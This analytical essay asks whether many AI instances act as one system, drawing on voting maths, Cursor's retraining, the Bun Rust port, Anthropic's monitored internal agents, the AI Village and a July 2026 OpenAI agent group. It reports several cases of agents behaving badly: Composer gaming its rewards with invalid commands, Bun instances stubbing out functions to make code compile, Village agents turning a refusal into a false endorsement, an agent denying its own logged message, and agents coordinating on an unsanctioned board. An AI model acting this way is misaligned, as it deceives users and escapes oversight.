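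These experiments are therefore better evidence about how teams fail than about how large a team of AGIs should be. A stronger agent could still settle too soon on facts everyone shares, and any agent has to wait when its step depends on another's. The best team size is much less likely to carry over to AGIs, since it already varies with the model, the task and the method of communication. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) warns against extrapolating from data on only one, four and 16 agents, even for today's models.

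### What a vote among copies adds

The simplest way to use 100 copies is to give them all the same question and take the majority answer. If their weights and contexts are identical, their answers differ mainly because the software chooses each token partly at random. The vote then finds the answer that the model gives most often, which may be wrong.

Voting corrects occasional mistakes but reinforces mistakes that most copies make. Suppose the question has two possible answers and each copy independently has a 60 per cent chance of being right. A majority of 100 copies will then be right about 97 per cent of the time. If each copy has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority will be right about 2 per cent of the time.

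In practice, the owner won't know which questions are of which kind. Suppose that on a fraction *r* of questions all the copies give the same answer, which is right 60 per cent of the time, and that on the rest they answer independently, as in the first example. Then *r* is also the correlation between any two copies' errors, and

chance that the majority is right = 0.6*r* + 0.973(1 − *r*)

The last column of the table gives 100/(1 + 99*r*), the number of fully independent copies whose share of correct votes would vary as much by chance as that of the 100 copies.

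| Correlation of errors | Majority of 100 is right | Equivalent independent copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 100 |
| 0.1 | 94% | 9 |
| 0.5 | 79% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 64% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 60% | 1 |

At a correlation of 0.5, going from 100 copies to a million would add almost no evidence, because the equivalent number of independent answers can never exceed 1/*r*. An owner who paid for a million answers would get about as much evidence as from two independent ones.

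The correlations in the table are invented, but Babu and colleagues' results show the effect in practice. Before any discussion, 15.8 per cent of DeepSeek V4 Pro agents' individual votes were correct, but only 7.7 per cent of the groups' decisions were. After ordinary discussion the figures were 47.4 and 43.1 per cent, so voting still didn't help. The shared facts probably misled all the agents in the same way. Identical weights may have contributed, but the same facts could have led agents running on different models to the same mistake.

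Instructions can make copies of one model behave differently. When Li and colleagues told one of four GPT-4.1 agents to argue against the others, accuracy on three tasks rose from 23.3 to 49.2 per cent. The same instruction cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 88.9 to 30.6 per cent, because those agents had already been sharing information well and the arguing disrupted this. An owner could therefore make copies disagree with a simple instruction, but would have to test whether it helped.

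### Teams of copies and teams of different models

Using different models is another way to reduce shared mistakes, though results so far are inconsistent. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on the web-search test. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model, while decentralised mixed teams scored 2 points higher. But many of the mixed teams combined strong models with weak ones, so the results reflect differences in ability as well as in how the models reason. Babu and colleagues found that their controller generally helped most when the agents were strong or came from different model families.

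The agents in these mixed teams could send messages, so their results don't show whether copies would coordinate better than different models when the agents can't communicate. Superrational cooperation assumes that copies would. A direct test would have two agents choose from the same list without contact and reward them only if they chose the same item.

There is a simple reason to expect copies to do better on that test. If a model chooses option *i* with probability *pᵢ*, and a different model chooses it with probability *qᵢ*, the chances of a match are

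two copies of the first model: the sum of *pᵢ*²

one copy of each model: the sum of *pᵢqᵢ*

Averaged over any two models, two copies of the same model are at least as likely to match as one copy of each, because (*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*)², the squared difference between the models' chances of choosing option *i*, can't be negative. Suppose one model chooses red 80 per cent of the time and blue 20 per cent, and the other does the reverse. Two copies of either model match 68 per cent of the time, while a mixed pair matches 32 per cent of the time.

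If the agents need to choose differently, for example to avoid doing the same task, the mixed pair succeeds 68 per cent of the time and the two copies only 32 per cent. The calculation also assumes that both copies see the same prompt, which copies in different jobs usually wouldn't.

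## What deployed agents and machine fleets have shown

Companies already run many more instances of one model at once than most of the team experiments did, and some retrain the model on what those instances did at work. These cases show how knowledge moves between instances in ordinary use, but they are weaker evidence than an experiment. Most of the figures come from the companies that make the systems. Nobody ran a matching group of agents without the shared channel, so it is hard to tell how much the sharing helped. The companies also don't call these systems AGI.

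### A model retrained on its users

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI models, including Tab, which suggests a programmer's next change. Cursor trains Tab on which suggestions users accept, and reports that the model handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor took between 1.5 and 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step, long enough for about 33 million more requests. A version trained this way made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher.

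Cursor now trains Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands, in a similar way. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (reinforcement learning). Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version and turns the users' reactions into rewards, which are scores for what the model did. Training adjusts all the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Cursor then tests the new version and releases it if it hasn't become noticeably worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so a lesson from a morning session can reach other users by the afternoon.

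Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of instances, but the token count allows a rough guess. An instance that wrote 50 tokens a second without a break would produce 900,000 tokens in five hours. Each billion tokens would then require about 1,100 such instances, or fewer if the count includes text that the model only read.

In a controlled test that gave some users a model retrained on use and others the old version, the new version's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies. This shows that retraining on use improves the model a little, which is much weaker than showing that every instance knows what the others found out.

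The rewards contain very little of what an instance finds out. They record whether a user kept an edit, and Jackson and colleagues say this signal is noisy enough to need large batches of data. If one instance discovers that a customer's payment program fails on 29 February, the next version of Composer won't contain any information about that program. At most, it may be slightly more likely to test dates.

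Bad habits can spread the same way. Cursor at first threw out any training example in which Composer sent an invalid command to a tool. Composer learned to send invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail, because it received no penalty for them. For example, if an attempt at a hard task succeeds 20 per cent of the time and earns +1 for success and −1 for failure, it earns −0.6 on average, while an invalid command earns zero. The behaviour continued until Cursor began to count invalid commands as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it lost nothing for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed this by monitoring how often the model made edits, and changed the rewards.

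The five-hour cycle also depends on short tasks. Most users react to an edit within an hour, so Cursor can train each version almost entirely on data that the same version produced, which makes the training more reliable. If an instance worked alone for a week before anyone judged the result, Cursor would have released more than 30 newer versions by the time the feedback arrived. An AGI doing long jobs would often face this problem.

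Composer's instances share habits through their weights, but they don't act together. Each serves its own user, and two of them may be working for rival companies. Cursor is also exploring versions tailored to particular organisations, which would know more about those organisations but have less in common with each other. Pathways AI, a newsletter, suggests keeping some specialised and some shared knowledge by letting each user's agent learn separately, merging the agents' weights, and repeating the process. It expects privacy and security concerns to rule this out between firms. The merging experiments also suggest that rare lessons might not survive many rounds.

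### Cars and robots

A company with a fleet of cars or robots can pool experience in much the same way. Tesla, the best-known example, collects recordings from customers' cars, trains its driving software on them and sends new versions back to the cars. Recorded experience is especially valuable for robots because, as Jackson and colleagues note, the physical world is much harder to simulate than a programmer's computer.

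Lessons about driving are likely to take longer to reach a fleet of cars than lessons about code take to reach coding agents. A programmer can undo a bad edit, but a bad driving update could kill someone, so the company has to test each version more thoroughly. Facts can reach the cars faster than skills because they don't require training. If one car finds a road closed, the company can mark the closure on a shared map within minutes, but it has to train a skill like driving on ice into the model's weights.

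Cars with the same software and the same map still need a rule for taking turns, for example at a narrow bridge. Navigation assistants that all choose the same side street have a similar problem.

### Sixty-four instances and one engineer

In May 2026, up to 64 instances of one model worked together to translate Bun, a program that runs software written in JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into another, Rust. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, which had bought Bun five months earlier. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the job covered 535,496 lines of Zig and took 11 days. He used about 50 workflows, each a loop that hands out tasks to instances and has other instances review the results. At the peak, four workflows ran at once with 16 instances each.

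The instances shared knowledge mainly through files. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the conclusions into a guide. A workflow then worked out how long the program needed each piece of data in memory and recorded the results in a table. The instances that translated the code worked from these two documents, so they all started with what earlier instances had learned.

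Even with the shared documents, the instances interfered with each other. About two minutes after Sumner started them on all 1,448 files, one instance ran a command that set aside unfinished changes in the folder they shared. Another ran the command that brings such changes back, and then an instance ran a command that discards them. The instances all had the same weights, guide and goal. Sumner solved the problem by having Claude ban those commands in the workflow's instructions. The work then went too slowly, so he split it among four workflows, each with its own working folder.

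Sumner also dealt with other faults by changing the instructions. When the task was to make the program compile (turn into a form that a computer can run), some instances replaced the faulty functions with empty ones and wrote long comments to justify such workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing instances to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and a few hours later the problem had gone. A lesson could therefore reach the whole group within hours, but this happened because a person noticed the fault and had the instructions changed.

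Sumner also deliberately withheld some information from the instances. At least two reviewers checked each change without seeing any of the author's reasoning. He wanted them to look for faults without the author's bias towards getting the code accepted, and full sharing would have defeated that purpose. In one case, a reviewer caught code that would have released the same memory twice.

Separate contexts can't remove blind spots that come from the weights. Bun's finished port from Zig to Rust introduced 19 known faults, most of them where code looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs the code inside a debug assertion, but Rust leaves it out of release builds, so a necessary step inside one disappeared. One instance of Claude wrote the code and other instances reviewed it. Bun's tests also missed these faults, and people might have too.

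The port passed the whole test suite on all six platforms, and Anthropic began using it in Claude Code, its programming tool. Willison (2026) found evidence of this use in his own installation of Claude Code, which had a higher Bun version number than the latest public release. His check doesn't cover Sumner's account of how the instances worked, and Sumner is an Anthropic employee describing an Anthropic model.

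At the prices customers pay, the work on the port before the merge would have cost about $165,000, or just under $10 an hour per instance if 64 instances had run for all 11 days. Sumner thinks the job would have taken three engineers a year, which comes to $720,000 at the $120 an hour used earlier. By that estimate, which nobody tested by doing the job by hand, the AI work cost less than a quarter as much, leaving out Sumner's own time. The instances read about 113 tokens for each one they wrote, and the provider had already processed most of the tokens they read at an earlier step.

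Sumner chose the goal and corrected the process, and the workflows divided up the tasks, although from outside the group looked like one very fast programmer. The job was also unusually well suited to this approach, because instances could translate most files separately and Bun already had a test suite with about a million checks.

### Thirty thousand agents at one company

Anthropic runs far more agents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on the company's most-used internal platform. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* puts the number at over 30,000. That is near the bottom of the range of estimates of how many copies of the first AGI would run, and it excludes the instances Anthropic runs for customers. These agents don't replace 30,000 employees,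 since Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any of the work the company measured, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

The agents made more than a billion decisions in August, or roughly one every 80 seconds for each agent. A monitoring program checks every action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 that month. A second system examines the records afterwards and picks out about 100,000 a week for further automated review. People look at about 50 of those.

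These figures give very little evidence about whether the agents form one system. The agents could be 30,000 unconnected sessions, each started by an employee for a separate task, or large teams that read each other's notes. Anthropic's published numbers don't show what the agents share or how long a lesson takes to spread. Mint reports that the company's monitoring should also catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents.

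METR, an outside group, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic redacted much of the review, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check.

### Shared records in the AI Village

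The AI Village is a much smaller group, but outsiders can see far more of what its agents share. In it, the research project AI Digest gives agents a common goal, a group chat, email, shared documents and their own computers. The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Village* describes an early version with four agents built on Claude, o3 and Gemini models. Kozobarich, an outside observer, reports in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the project has grown to 27 agents, which run for eight hours a day.

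Each agent also has a memory file. After 40 actions, the agent chooses what to add, and when the file grows too long, the agent summarizes it and works from the summary. Each session starts with the file and recent chat messages in the agent's context.

In the Village, a chat message can reach the other agents almost at once, but a lesson in a document may never reach them. Agents write guides for newcomers but don't direct the newcomers to them. They write down what they have learned from a mistake, then later rediscover it. They can now search the Village's history, but this has made little difference. Kozobarich compares this with the TerraLingua study, in which agents in a simulated world could leave written records for their successors. Those records made knowledge more stable only when later agents read, changed and combined them.

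False claims sometimes spread better than true lessons. During a project to reduce poverty, the agents built a tool for checking who qualifies for benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automatic refusal. The agents treated it as an endorsement and saved it in memory to mention in every later approach. By the end, they were telling people that Heifer's teams used the tool to check more than 100 million people. Storage may explain part of the difference, because a claim in a memory file enters the agent's context in every session, whereas an agent has to look for a lesson in a document. Summaries also tend to include a conclusion but omit the doubts about it.

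Sharing a record also did not always lead agents to believe the same thing. In a game with secret saboteurs, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced in the chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having said so. Another agent produced the log with the time of the message. The first agent kept denying it, and some of the others couldn't find the message. By the end of the day the group had lost confidence in the record, even though it was accurate.

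The agents often agreed with one another, but that didn't make them work as one competent agent. When AI Digest offered them a tool for asking people to do physical tasks, they took five minutes to expand a scavenger hunt into a worldwide project with buried time capsules, environmental sensors and events across 24 time zones. Each addition made sense given the last, but no agent asked whether the whole project was possible.

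The Village mixes models from several developers, so it can't show how well copies of one model would have done. Copies might understand each other's notes better, but they could also be quicker to accept each other's mistakes.

### Whether the July 2026 group was one agent

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents shared findings on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined a common effort. Commentators have disagreed about how to describe the group.

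Pathways AI classifies groups of agents by whether one or several members lead, one or several people give the instructions, and the models come from one or several companies. It describes the July group as having several leaders, arguably one source of instructions, and models from one company. The table classifies the other cases the same way.

| Group | Who gave the instructions | Source of the models | Who coordinated the work |
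|---|---|---|---|
| Composer | Many customers | Cursor | Nobody, since the instances worked separately |
| Bun port | One engineer | Anthropic | The engineer, through workflows |
| Anthropic's internal agents | The company's staff | Anthropic | Not public |
| AI Village | AI Digest, though agents sometimes chose their own goals | Several companies | The agents, mostly by chat |
| July 2026 group | One set of test jobs | OpenAI | Leaders that emerged among the agents |

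The July group comes closest to the copies people have in mind when they raise the one-system objection, because its members had a single provider and shared their findings without human direction. Yet Pathways AI calls it "close to true multi-agency". Agents became leaders almost entirely because of what they happened to come across and pass on. If that is right, predicting the group would have required knowing which agent had seen what, which is a reason to model it as many agents.

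Ananthaswamy (2026), in *Minsky's Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack*, gives more weight to the group as a whole. He argues that interacting agents can plausibly do things that none of them could do alone, as termites a few millimetres long build nests six or seven metres high. He also cites researchers from Canada and Germany who showed in 2025 that a group of simple agents following simple rules can be mathematically equivalent to one larger agent that learns from many environments at once.

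A simplified bee colony shows how such an equivalence could work. Suppose scouts choose between two nest sites, and advertise each in proportion to its quality. Let *x* be the share that favours site A, and let *a* and *b* be the qualities of the two sites. If scouts copy the advertisements they meet, then

new share for site A = *xa*/(*xa* + (1 − *x*)*b*)

If site A is twice as good as the other site and half the scouts favour it at first, its share rises to two thirds, then to four fifths. A single learner that chose site A more often after each good result there could shift its choices in the same way. No scout has to visit both sites, so the colony can behave like one decision-maker even though no member knows all that the colony has learned.

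The result doesn't directly apply to agents built on language models, which have their own instructions and contexts and don't all follow one simple rule. About 500 of the 1,200 agents in July didn't join the common effort, so predicting that every agent would act like the majority would have been wrong for about four in ten. That alone doesn't prove they were separate agents, since a well-organised group also gives its members different jobs. The 500 would count as part of one agent if they stayed out because of a plan for the whole group, and as separate agents if each just continued with its own task.
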